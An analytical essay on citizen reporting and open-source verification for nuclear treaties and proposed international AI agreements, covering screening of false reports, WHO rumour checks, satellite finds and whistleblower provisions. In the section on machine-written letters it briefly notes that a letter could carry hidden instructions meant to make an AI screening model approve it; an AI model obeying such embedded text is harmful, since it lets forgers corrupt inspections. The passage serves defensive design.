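Philippe and Mian (2022), in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, defend the treaty's lack of detail by arguing that Cold War agreements needed elaborate rules because each side assumed the other would cheat. A country that joined the ban treaty would instead show the world that it was taking apart its whole weapons programme, including the institutions, policies and laws behind it. A new law requiring and protecting citizens' reports would be convincing evidence, because only a government that did not mean to comply would have much to lose from it.

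The treaty's members met in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. There is no sign that they returned to the Rotblat clause at any of these meetings. They came closest in 2025, when the treaty's scientific advisers urged members to develop their own ability to analyse nuclear forces, according to Nuclear Ban Daily (2025). This would make members less dependent on what the nuclear powers choose to tell them, but the work would be done by governments and experts rather than ordinary citizens.

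When the 2026 conference opened, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that verification was among the conference's aims. The conference ended with a political declaration and nine decisions. The main result described in Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) is an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons use and testing.

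None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, so a duty to report under it would for now apply only in countries without nuclear weapons of their own. Members could still add this duty without rewriting the treaty, by adopting an additional protocol. A nuclear-armed state that joined before disarming would also have to agree to a binding plan for eliminating its weapons, and the other members could ask that the plan include a reporting law.

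## How could inspectors tell true reports from false ones?

A law that requires people to report violations will bring inspectors many reports, most of them probably wrong. When Western Australia required trained professionals to report suspected child abuse, investigators substantiated only about 13 per cent of the reports. Reports from members of the public about military secrets would probably be substantiated even less often.

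Portnoy worried that a flood of false reports would slow the inspectorate down and that unclear ones could set off repeated crises. Rotblat added that a violator might send false reports to discredit the system, and compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft.

Inspectors may be unable to tell whether even an honest report describes a violation. The farmer who wrote about guards, night deliveries and a new power line was telling the truth, but the warehouse might still hold whisky, and confirming that the farmer is honest does not show what is inside.

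### Screening a thousand letters

Suppose the inspectorate receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which 5 are true. Its staff read them all and pass on the ones they find credible, including 80 per cent of the true reports but only 5 per cent of the false ones. On average, they pass on 4 true reports and about 50 false ones, so only about 7 per cent of the reports they pass on are true. The share is low even with good screening because the inspectorate received 199 false reports for every true one.

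A second, equally accurate team then examines the 54 remaining reports using a method unrelated to the first team's. On average it passes 3.2 true reports and 2.5 false ones, so about 56 per cent of those it passes are true. Inspectors could reasonably visit six sites if they expected to find violations at three of them. But the two teams have also rejected nearly two of the five true reports.

| Stage | True reports left | False reports left | Share that are true |
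|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After one screen | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| After two independent screens | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |
| After two screens, if half the surviving false reports fool both | 3.2 | 26 | 11% |
| After two screens that make identical mistakes | 4 | 50 | 7% |

The rise in the share of true reports from 7 to 56 per cent depends on the second team making different mistakes from the first. If both teams ask the same questions and consult the same files, the second may approve everything the first did and only add delay. A forger might also have written half of the false reports that passed the first check so that they would pass both. If all of those pass the second check, only about 11 per cent of the final group are true.

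Seemingly independent checks on a report may not be independent. An Iraqi engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999 told intelligence officers there that Iraq had built germ-weapon laboratories on trucks. American analysts knew him as Curveball and had hardly any direct access to him. They believed that other informants confirmed his story, although American military intelligence had already judged one of those informants a fabricator. The US secretary of state presented the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003. UN inspectors found no such laboratories in Iraq, but the invasion went ahead the next month. The engineer later admitted making the story up.

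A violator could also send more false reports. If it added 10,000 to the original 1,000 letters, two independent screens would leave about 27 false reports and the same 3.2 true ones, and the share of true reports would fall to about 10 per cent. At an hour per letter, one person would need more than five years for the first reading alone. The inspectorate could apply a stricter test but would then lose more of the true reports.

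### Portnoy's three steps

Portnoy complained that other supporters of inspection by the people had noticed these problems without trying to solve them. He proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. The inspectorate forwards reports about one country to a rival power, which compares them with its own intelligence and decides whether to pursue them. Portnoy hoped that most reports would end here.
2. The rival confronts the accused government, which has to explain itself. It can submit documents and, when necessary, let inspectors visit the site.
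3. If the accused government cannot or will not show that it has complied, or put the violation right, it faces sanctions.

A rival power has good satellites and a strong motive to look, but its satellites can check the farmer's report of a power line much more easily than the technician's account of the machines inside the warehouse. The rival would do better to drop only the reports that its intelligence contradicts, because dropping every report it could not confirm would remove the ones that add most to what it already knows.

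Forwarding the letters also gives them to a foreign intelligence service. A patriot who would write to a neutral inspectorate might refuse to write if the letter would end up there, and a prosecutor could more easily call writing it spying. Portnoy answered a related objection, that the letters might reveal lawful military secrets, by saying that satellites and missile submarines had already made much of that secrecy obsolete, but this does not help the person who wrote the letter.

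Portnoy also asked whether a rival would misuse its power to demand inspections. He argued that both governments would want the agreement to survive and so would be reasonable, but admitted that international politics often doesn't work this way. One government might sincerely believe that only a visit could settle whether a report was true, while the other believed the visit's only purpose was espionage. He therefore wanted citizens' reports to play a supporting role until governments had learned to trust the procedure.

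His model was the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined individuals' complaints against governments. It had received more than 4,600 applications by September 1970. It rejected about 4,400 of them without asking the government concerned for comment, and about 150 more after hearing from the government. Of the remaining 53, it joined together 39 that raised the same issue. Only about 18 cases went on to the Committee of Ministers or the European Court of Human Rights. (Portnoy's figures are approximate and do not quite add up.)

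These figures make repeated crises seem less likely, because governments had to answer only about 200 complaints in 17 years, roughly one a month across all member countries. They are less reassuring about accuracy. The Commission's lawyers could reject many applications on paper, for instance because the applicant had not yet tried the courts at home, but nobody can tell from paper alone whether a warehouse contains centrifuges. The figures also do not show how many rejected applicants had a good case.

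### A trial on multiple-warhead missiles

Portnoy wanted to try his procedure on missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. He considered them potentially the most destabilising nuclear weapons yet developed, because they might let one side destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. When he wrote, the United States had begun deploying them and the Soviet Union had begun testing them. The two governments were already meeting in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

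He proposed a ban on both testing and deployment. Each side could detect the other's tests from outside, but an inspector would have to stand within a few feet of a missile to count its warheads, and the owner could change them before the visit. Citizens' reports would help to detect banned deployment. Both countries would publish the agreement regularly in their newspapers, and each would mail test letters from inside the other. Staff borrowed from the United Nations would receive and sort the mail. Each government would check the reports about the other against its own intelligence, and could raise the serious ones at a SALT session or in a subcommittee.

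This was a sensible place to start because neither government would have depended mainly on the letters. The test ban would have restrained the Soviet Union, and Congress and the press would probably have revealed American cheating. Raising a report in a closed meeting is also less likely to start a crisis than announcing it. But the SALT agreements of 1972 did not ban multiple warheads, and the Soviet Union soon deployed its own. The two governments set up a private commission to discuss compliance but made no arrangement for letters from citizens.

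### How the World Health Organization checks rumours

Public health already uses a procedure of this kind. The International Health Regulations require almost every country to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that might spread abroad. WHO used to depend on notifications from governments, but China was slow to disclose the SARS epidemic that began in 2002. Governments rewrote the rules in 2005 so that WHO could also use unofficial information, such as news stories and messages from doctors.

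Article 9 requires WHO to assess an unofficial report and consult the government concerned before acting on it. Under Article 10, WHO asks that government to verify the report. Within 24 hours, the government must reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and supply what information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, which can include a visit.

If the government declines the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO can tell other countries what it knows. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows a recent change to this rule, from WHO "may" share the information to WHO "should" share it. The new wording took effect in September 2025, though eleven countries rejected the amendments.

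WHO makes such requests routinely, though delays continue, according to its *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The best-known request concerned a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that WHO staff had learned of online. WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January.

In 2025 WHO sent 255 verification requests, and governments answered 61 per cent of them within 24 hours, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). WHO did not explain in its report what happened to the other 100 or so. At the World Health Assembly in May 2026, Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for more information about these delays. WHO also assessed 472 events in 2025 and substantiated 396, or 84 per cent. These figures combine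 official notifications and unofficial reports, so they do not show how often the unofficial reports were right.

A weapons inspectorate could copy WHO's private enquiry and deadline. A missed deadline would be easy to detect, and a treaty could make it trigger an inspection automatically, which the health rules do not. But the inspectorate should not copy the rule of consulting the government before doing anything else. An epidemic keeps producing patients while officials delay, whereas a government could use 24 hours to empty a small laboratory and start looking for whoever reported it. WHO may also keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified", while a weapons inspectorate would have to do so as a normal rule.

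### Should inspectors read anonymous letters?

Rotblat wanted the inspectorate to disregard anonymous reports. Before acting on a report from someone who gave their name, it would check that the person was acting in good faith, and it might penalise deliberate lies. But Bohn wanted telephone offices where people could report anonymously, and Scher wants secure channels, including anonymous ones, for exposing secret AI projects.

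The screening example shows how Rotblat's rule could lead inspectors to miss violations. Suppose that 3 of the 5 true reports and 700 of the 995 false ones are anonymous. If the inspectorate follows the rule and ignores these, then applies two independent screens to the rest, it ends up with 1.3 true reports instead of 3.2, and 0.7 false ones instead of 2.5. It avoids about two mistaken visits but misses about two more violations. If the violation is a hidden nuclear bomb, missing it is worse than making a mistaken visit. The rule would exclude fewer true reports if people with real knowledge nearly always signed their letters, but they have the most reason not to.

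One of the most valuable disclosures of the Second World War was a set of anonymous letters that reached the British embassy in Oslo in November 1939. They described German work on radar, rockets and other weapons. Several officials in London dismissed them as a German trick. The physicist R. V. Jones took them seriously, partly because some of the technical details made sense, and used the letters throughout the war. Their author was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German scientist and research director at the electrical company Siemens. The letters contained mistakes, but inspectors could have checked much of what Mayer wrote without knowing his name.

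Rotblat's concern is still reasonable, because inspectors often need to ask informants how they know something, but they can do this without exposing them. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer and learns the informant's name before it pays a reward. Many newspapers run encrypted websites where a source can return under a code name to answer questions. Penalties for lying would be harder to combine with anonymity, and might frighten the farmer, who could fear punishment if the warehouse turned out to hold whisky. The penalties should apply only to people who knew their report was false.

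Scher also suggests that organisations capable of restricted research should regularly submit signed statements from perhaps five or more employees in different divisions, each declaring that no such research is under way or planned. If an anonymous letter contradicted the statements, inspectors could start by questioning the signatories and would not have to look for the letter's writer. The signatories might all be lying or unaware of the project, but each would have to defend their statement.

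### Letters written by machines

In 1958, a government would have needed a large office of good writers to produce 10,000 convincing false letters. A language model can now write that many in an afternoon, in different styles and with plausible technical details.

Software developers have already had trouble telling true reports from false ones. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. Their leader, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about one in twenty described a real flaw. Checking a single report could take several people's time. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. Most of these senders probably only wanted money, and a government trying to bury a true report under false ones could be far more persistent.

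Forged documents have become easier to make too. AppZen, a company that checks expense claims, told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14 per cent of the fraudulent documents it had found in September, compared with none a year earlier. That figure excludes any forgeries AppZen missed. A purchase order for unusual steel is not much harder to fake than a restaurant bill, so inspectors should no longer give much weight to a document's appearance or a letter's correct use of jargon.

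Forgery also lets guilty governments dismiss real evidence as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic on American voters. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation won back some support when voters had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI-generated video was common, so video evidence may be easier to dismiss now.

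The inspectorate could use AI to group similar letters and compare their claims with public records. This would handle much of the extra volume, but two AI screens might not be independent, since similar models may miss the same forgery. A letter could also contain hidden instructions meant to make the model approve it. Scher raises this kind of problem about AI systems that review a laboratory's code, which would have to resist manipulation. At least one screen should therefore rely on evidence other than the text, such as a satellite photograph, an interview or a sample of dust from the workshop.

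Cryptography could help inspectors check that an anonymous report comes from a member of a particular group. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described a suitable method in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001). Each member of the group has a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which anyone can look up. A member signs the report using their own private key and the other members' public keys. The inspectorate can then confirm that someone in the group signed it, but cannot tell who. The other members do not have to cooperate or even know.

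A signature that proves a letter came from a member of a group, without revealing which one, would stop forgers who had no member's private key. A secret weapons plant is unlikely to publish its employees' public keys, so the group might have to be a larger one, such as a national engineering society. The government could still order a loyal engineer to sign false letters. A true letter might also contain a detail that only three people knew, in which case the signature would not hide its author for long.

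## What can citizens see with satellites, phones and open data?

A photograph has an advantage over an anonymous letter because inspectors don't have to trust the sender if they can photograph the same place themselves. From 2011, the US State Department explored how much evidence of this kind ordinary people could collect with phones and computers.

### Gottemoeller's public challenge

Rose Gottemoeller's *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud* (2011), a lecture at Stanford University, began the revival of societal verification. Gottemoeller had negotiated New START with Russia and was running the State Department's arms control bureau. Her model was a 2009 contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. More than 4,300 teams entered, and a team from the Massachusetts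 Institute of Technology won in under nine hours.

The winners promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited that person, $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, and so on. This gave even people who would never see a balloon a reason to recruit others. The payments for one balloon could never exceed $4,000, so the prize was sure to cover them.

Gottemoeller imagined a "public verification challenge" along the same lines. A country that wanted to prove it had no extra missiles in the woods would invite its own citizens to look for them, under international supervision. In speeches the next year she credited Rotblat with the idea, though he had wanted citizens to expose a government that was cheating, and she wanted a government to recruit them to help show that it was complying.

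A government that was cheating could decline to hold the contest or keep its missiles where the public cannot go, whereas DARPA put its balloons in plain view. Gottemoeller herself mentioned caves, underground sites and the danger that a government would rig the search. Failure to find real missiles would be stronger evidence of compliance if the public had found dummy missiles that the organisers hid beforehand, as in Szilard's game.

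No government appears to have held such a challenge. The State Department instead ran a contest for ideas on how the public could support transparency in arms control. It drew more than 500 entries, according to Middlebury's *MIIS Student Wins National Innovation in Arms Control Challenge*, and the $5,000 first prize went to a website that taught people about nuclear issues through popular culture. Within a year, the department was seeking tools to help inspectors instead of ideas for what citizens could do, according to its *Announcement of the 2013 Innovation in Arms Control Challenge* (2013).

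### Phones as earthquake and radiation detectors

Gottemoeller's most specific proposal was an app for detecting nuclear tests. Phones contain accelerometers, the small motion sensors used to rotate the screen. If thousands of phones resting on tables shake at the same moment, the ground has probably shaken.

The State Department and a Pentagon agency asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to examine ideas like this. JASON's *Open and Crowd-Sourced Data for Treaty Verification* (2014) includes a calculation of how many phones it would take to detect a one-kiloton explosion from 370 kilometres away. One phone is far too crude, but combining the readings of N phones improves the ratio of signal to random noise by the square root of N. The number needed is therefore

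N = (5 × noise × √bandwidth ÷ (√3 × signal))²

The 5 means that the signal must be five times the noise, and the √3 appears because each phone measures motion in three directions. JASON put the signal at 0.0003 metres per second squared, the noise of an iPhone 5 at 0.002 metres per second squared per root hertz, and the bandwidth at 10 hertz. Its answer was 400 phones, but these figures give about 3,700. The smaller number results only if one leaves out the bandwidth.

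Any large town could supply either number. The assumption that the phones' noise is independent matters more, because averaging cannot remove a disturbance that affects them all, such as a passing train. JASON acknowledged that nobody had shown the noise to be independent, and that phones are not fixed firmly to the ground.

Engineers have since made phones into earthquake detectors. Richard Allen and colleagues reported in *Global Earthquake Detection and Warning Using Android Phones* (2025) that Google's network had detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month. There is no public record of anyone using it to detect a nuclear test. A government can test far from any town, and the official network of 170 seismic stations already detects kiloton explosions almost anywhere. Phones would help most with smaller tests near cities, but a careful violator would avoid testing there.

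Citizens have had more success measuring radiation. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, many people in Japan wanted readings that did not come from the government or the power company. Volunteers in a group called Safecast built Geiger counters with GPS, attached them to cars, and put the readings online for anyone to use. The group has published well over 100 million readings.

Mark Coletti and colleagues (2017) checked some of this work in *Validation of Safecast data by comparison to a U.S. Department of Energy Fukushima Prefecture aerial survey*. The two sets of measurements were highly correlated, although the American government's were generally higher. Amateurs with home-built instruments had therefore reliably mapped where the contamination was worse, though their absolute readings were less certain.

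Such a map would be much less useful for finding a secret weapons plant. JASON pointed out that a well-run nuclear site keeps radiation at or below the natural background, and that air absorbs gamma rays within a kilometre or two. Drivers with Geiger counters might discover an accident, but could pass the technician's warehouse every day without an unusual reading.

Sensors can also endanger the people who carry them. Physics Today's *Key US official calls for new technologies to better verify nuclear pacts* reports Gottemoeller's warning that a network of phones would have to conceal the owners' identities. A reading is useful only with a time and a place, which may be enough for the police to identify the phone's owner.

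### Videos and posts

NTI distinguished between mobilising people to produce new information and observing what people already publish. Observation has produced more results because it doesn't need volunteers who care about arms control.

In one early experiment, Sandia National Laboratories and the company Recorded Future ran software over web sources in several languages to see whether it could help monitor chemical and biological agreements, according to The Living Library. They tested it on past events that resembled treaty violations. This is easier than spotting a new violation, because the researchers already know which event to look for.

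In July 2014, a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. Within minutes, an American military analyst found evidence of who had fired it in a post on a Russian social network. In the post, pro-Russian separatists who did not yet know what they had hit claimed to have shot down a Ukrainian cargo plane.

The best-known use of citizens' videos in a weapons investigation followed the attack of 21 August 2013 on Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. Residents uploaded footage of the victims and the rockets, and nine days later the US government said it had identified a hundred videos. Analysts abroad compared the wreckage across videos and matched a large, unusual rocket to earlier attacks and to footage of government forces. UN inspectors, who were already in Damascus, visited the sites and confirmed that rockets had delivered the nerve agent sarin.

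The images did not settle where the rockets were launched. Human Rights Watch used the inspectors' measurements to trace the rockets' direction back to a military base about nine kilometres away. Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, two American weapons specialists, then calculated from pictures of the large rocket that it could fly only about two kilometres. The Syrian government might still have fired from somewhere closer, but the calculation showed that outsiders could confidently identify the wrong launch site.

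The Ghouta case resembles Rotblat's scheme more than most open-source work does, since Syrians were collecting evidence against their own government. They lived in a rebel-held area, though, where the government could bomb them but not easily arrest them. The attack was also obvious to residents, whereas people living near the chemists who made the sarin would have had nothing to film.

### Silos in the desert

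In her Stanford lecture, Gottemoeller praised a student, Tamara Patton, who had measured buildings at Pakistan's Khushab plutonium complex using free satellite images and basic trigonometry. Patton turned the measurements into a three-dimensional model to study how much the site could produce. Six years later she was one of the three people who proposed the Rotblat clause.

Another student project shows how such work can go wrong. A group at Georgetown University studied the tunnels in which China hides missiles and suggested that it might have as many as 3,000 warheads, when most specialists believed it had a few hundred. A Pentagon advisory board nevertheless treated the project as a proof of concept, according to The Living Library's *Use big data and crowdsourcing to detect nuclear proliferation, says DSB*. The students had shown that outsiders could gather a great deal of material about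 tunnels, but their warhead estimate depended on a series of assumptions that photographs could not check.

Analysts made a more solid discovery in 2021. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, working with the Middlebury Institute in California, searched commercial images of China's northern deserts for inflatable domes like those that had covered silo construction at a known training site. They found about 120 construction sites near Yumen, arranged in a grid roughly three kilometres apart. A month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, and an American military researcher soon identified a third. Later counts put the total at around 320 silos.

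The US military command responsible for nuclear weapons responded that the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along. The images added little to what Washington knew, but people elsewhere no longer had to take its word for it. The images could not show how many silos held missiles, which is the more important number. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated, presumably using secret sources, that China had loaded more than 100 silos. China had not broken a treaty, because none limits its silos.

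A handful of specialists did nearly all of this work. Bansak (2012) distinguished expert analysis from verification by the crowd and thought the crowd had more promise. So far the experts have achieved more, because they know what a silo under construction looks like and have time to search thousands of square kilometres of desert.

### When a government withholds the pictures

The strongest recent example comes from the 2026 war in the Persian Gulf, where journalists documented damage without the usual American satellite images. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* counted at least 228 damaged structures and items of equipment across 15 American military sites. The newspaper worked out the locations shown in 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and compared 109 of them with images from Sentinel-2,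 a free European satellite programme.

Iran had good reason to publish the pictures that most embarrassed the United States, and might have altered some. Comparing them with Sentinel-2 images helps detect alteration, but Sentinel-2's finest pixels are ten metres wide, so it can confirm the loss of a hangar better than the loss of a radar dish. The comparison also doesn't correct for Iran's choice of which pictures to release. Even so, an American newspaper used Iran's pictures to show that the damage was greater than the US government had publicly admitted.

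The *Post* had to use them because American companies were withholding theirs. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarises an account by the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. The US government feared that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. Planet Labs told customers that it was limiting access at the government's request. Another company, Vantor, had started limiting access earlier and cited its own policies. The limits also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) notes that images of these areas help people assess harm to civilians.

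SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery, but in late November Militarnyi described the restoration as only partial. Washington did not need to pass a law to limit the imagery, because it is the satellite companies' largest customer. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the limits worked, since Chinese and other suppliers quickly offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, the limits hindered reporters and aid workers more than the Iranian army.

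NTI had warned in 2014 that companies own much of the data and can refuse access for any reason, so a treaty cannot rely on an uninterrupted supply. Without a rule protecting access, open-source monitoring is weakest when a powerful government has something to hide. Under earlier arms control treaties, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites and other national technical means. A new treaty could likewise forbid members to block commercial images of declared sites, perhaps with an exception for wartime.

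### Whose government are they watching?

Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account, but most open-source analysts study foreign governments. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, a paper by the organisers of Princeton's 2023 workshop, calls this a fundamental change and attributes it partly to money and access. Satellite companies vet their customers and need to make a profit, which favours the Western groups that already do most of this work.

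The workshop report describes a cycle in which a government names a country as a threat, analysts buy pictures of that country, the press covers their findings, and politicians call for an investigation, which raises new questions for the analysts. The cycle rests on the assumption that anything hidden is suspicious. The report calls the resulting pattern a "selective gaze", a term from the scholars Delf Rothe and David Shim.

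Uneven searching can distort the evidence even if every finding is correct. Suppose two countries each have ten secret sites, and analysts search 90 per cent of one country and 10 per cent of the other. On average they will find nine sites in the first and one in the second, and readers may conclude that the first country cheats nine times as much. People in the first country will notice who is doing the searching. The organisers feared that monitoring without Rotblat's purpose would increase mistrust between governments and might even encourage an arms race.

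Open-source analysts can answer part of this from their own record. The field grew out of work by American researchers in the 1980s on both American and Soviet weapons, and the false claims about Iraq in 2003 led more analysts to check what the US and British governments said. Korda and Kristensen, who found the silos at Hami, also found plans in US Air Force budget papers that suggested American nuclear weapons might return to a base in England. Some participants in the workshop argued that a loose community with varied motives makes discoveries that an organised profession would miss. CNS, a research centre in Monterey whose analysts use these tools, had earlier accepted the need for caution but argued that dismissing the tools would be a mistake.

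These replies show that analysts can examine their own side, but not that they examine it as closely as they examine others. The obvious remedy is more analysts in more countries, but that may put them in danger. In *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*, Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim debated this from Egypt, India and Malaysia. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan noted that even Google Maps had met opposition in India for showing sensitive sites. She thought it might be irresponsible to encourage people in some countries to take part, and doubted that many would want to, since they often see arms control as a tool of Western domination.

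Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, the Malaysian contributor, doubted that a legal duty like Rotblat's could overcome this cynicism on its own and thought self-interest was a better starting point. Malaysia passed a strict export law after investigators looked into a Malaysian engineering firm's alleged role in making parts for Libya's uranium programme. Engineers there now have a reason to watch for suspicious orders, whatever they think of the nuclear powers.

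### What outsiders can see of AI

The largest AI data centres are at least as easy to spot as missile silos. They cover many hectares and need power lines, substations and rows of cooling equipment. Since November 2025 the research group Epoch AI has published estimates of their capacity, based on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its analysts can count the cooling fans on a roof to estimate how much heat the building is designed to remove, and therefore how much electricity the chips can use.

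Local people have already caught a discrepancy this way. In 2025 the company xAI was powering its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines. It had applied for a permit for 15, and the mayor said only 15 were in use. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a campaign group, had the site photographed from the air with a heat-sensitive camera, and 33 of the 35 turbines there were hot. This was much closer to Rotblat's idea than the silo discoveries were, because people were checking a company and officials in their own country.

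A data centre's power supply gives a rough estimate of how many chips it can run. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. A treaty could require members to declare every data centre above a certain size, and outsiders could then look for large sites missing from the list. A government might disguise a data centre as a factory or put it underground, but it would still have to supply the power and get rid of the heat.

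Such a search would not show what the chips are doing. The same 70,000 chips could be answering customers' questions, forecasting the weather or running restricted research, and an operator can switch between these in minutes without any change visible from outside. A long training run may make a site's power use rise and fall in a distinctive pattern, but the public usually does not have the power records, which are held by the utility and the operator.

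Small experiments are even harder to find. A restricted experiment on 500 chips would use about 0.7 megawatts, which is less than one per cent of the 100-megawatt site's power and no more than some large office buildings use. Published papers offer little help. Flyorov could infer a bomb project when physicists stopped publishing, but AI companies already keep much of their best work secret. An inspectorate would need access to the computers, or a report from someone who worked on them, to learn whether a particular experiment broke the rules.

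## What would a duty to report ask of AI researchers?

Since 2024, researchers have published several proposals for international agreements on advanced AI, and most rely on insiders to reveal secret work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and finds that five would protect whistleblowers. It sorts the measures in all eight into 34 kinds, from satellite surveillance to chip registries, none of which is a legal duty for individuals to report a violation.

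A duty to report would also be harder to write for AI than for nuclear weapons. An AI researcher, unlike someone hiding a warhead, might break a treaty without realising it. The experiment might use only a few chips in an ordinary office, and hardly anyone else might know about it.

### Protection without a duty

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China might check each other's AI projects. They wanted whistleblowers to have guaranteed asylum and a way to report that would work even under intense state surveillance, and they wanted inspectors to be able to interview AI staff. They rated both the whistleblower protections and the interviews highly feasible and thought they could be ready in under a year, whereas many technical methods would need years of research. That seems realistic for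 the interviews and the asylum guarantee, but less so for the reporting channel, because a government that watches a researcher's phone, home and office could notice a message to a foreign body in several ways.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. A whistleblower reveals a violation on purpose, while someone in an interview may reveal one by accident, for example by contradicting a colleague. Intelligence agencies don't need the other country's cooperation, but third countries may find it hard to check the agencies' findings.

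Their whistleblower programme assumes that the government may have put cameras in the office and tampered with employees' computers, so encryption would not help much. The employer would have to send its relevant staff regularly to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had something to report. This is similar to the Cold War proposal to question leading scientists and engineers regularly. The programme puts a duty on the employer, but employees can still choose to say nothing during the visit.

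Baker and colleagues concede that all this might fail against a government that divided up the work, chose loyal people and had them all lie. They also consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out small experiments.

The fullest legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out inspections.

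Their draft protects anyone who gives credible information in good faith about an actual or planned violation, along with their relatives and close associates. Employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against these people, member countries would offer them asylum and safe-conduct papers, and retaliation would itself break the treaty. But the draft does not require researchers to report violations. Only governments have that duty, and one that discovers an illegal training run must tell the technical body and stop the run.

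The United Nations text of the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention covers the duty to report and the protection of informants in separate sections. Negotiators could likewise add a duty to report to the AI draft without rewriting its protections. The duty might also make the scheme easier to defend. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but warned that this could look like paying citizens to defect. That accusation would be much weaker if a country's own law required its citizens to report.

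A more serious weakness in the draft is that either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory after a report. Inspectors can visit a suspected site only if the coalition's executive council agrees unanimously, and the council would at first consist of those two countries. A refusal would look suspicious, but a researcher who had risked prison to report a secret laboratory might reasonably expect the report to lead to more than suspicion.

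Scher's later catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on research also includes protections and rewards for whistleblowers, but no obligation to speak. One of two other measures that come closer to a duty is a signed statement from five or more employees that no restricted research is under way. It is modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law under which chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for certifying false ones. An employee who knew of restricted research would have to lie, refuse to sign or report it. Scher admits that the statements would not work against a highly competent violator, which could choose signatories who knew nothing about the research.

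In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activity that fell outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled almost 700 pages and described illegal mail opening, surveillance of journalists and other abuses. So people in a very secretive organisation will sometimes obey a duty to report. But these employees were reporting to their own boss, who wanted to know, and much of what they described had already ended.

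### Would a researcher recognise a violation?

Some of the telltale signs that Melman wanted to publish were ones a machinist could identify without understanding the missile. One example is a gyroscope part accurate to millionths of an inch, which is the same part whatever the factory plans to use it for.

Some violations of an AI treaty would be about as easy to recognise. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The draft agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An engineer can estimate a run's total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time.

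The draft measures computing power in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. By its estimate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit, so 1,600 would reach the upper limit in the same time. An engineer who keeps 1,600 H100s busy with one training run for a month can be sure that the run is illegal. Someone working on a smaller run can ask whether inspectors came. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, and a technician can check for violations by counting the chips.

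Research is much harder to judge, because the draft defines most restricted research by its effects. It covers new training methods that would "significantly increase" the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to build it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. (The draft also restricts the design of faster AI chips, which a chip designer would have no trouble recognising.)

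Suppose a researcher at a medical software company finds a way to use a tenth of the usual computing power to train a model that reads X-rays. The method is legal if it works only on X-rays, but if it works equally well on general-purpose language models, it is the kind of discovery the treaty was meant to prevent. The researcher may be unable to find out which is true without running the experiment that the treaty forbids, and a colleague knows even less.

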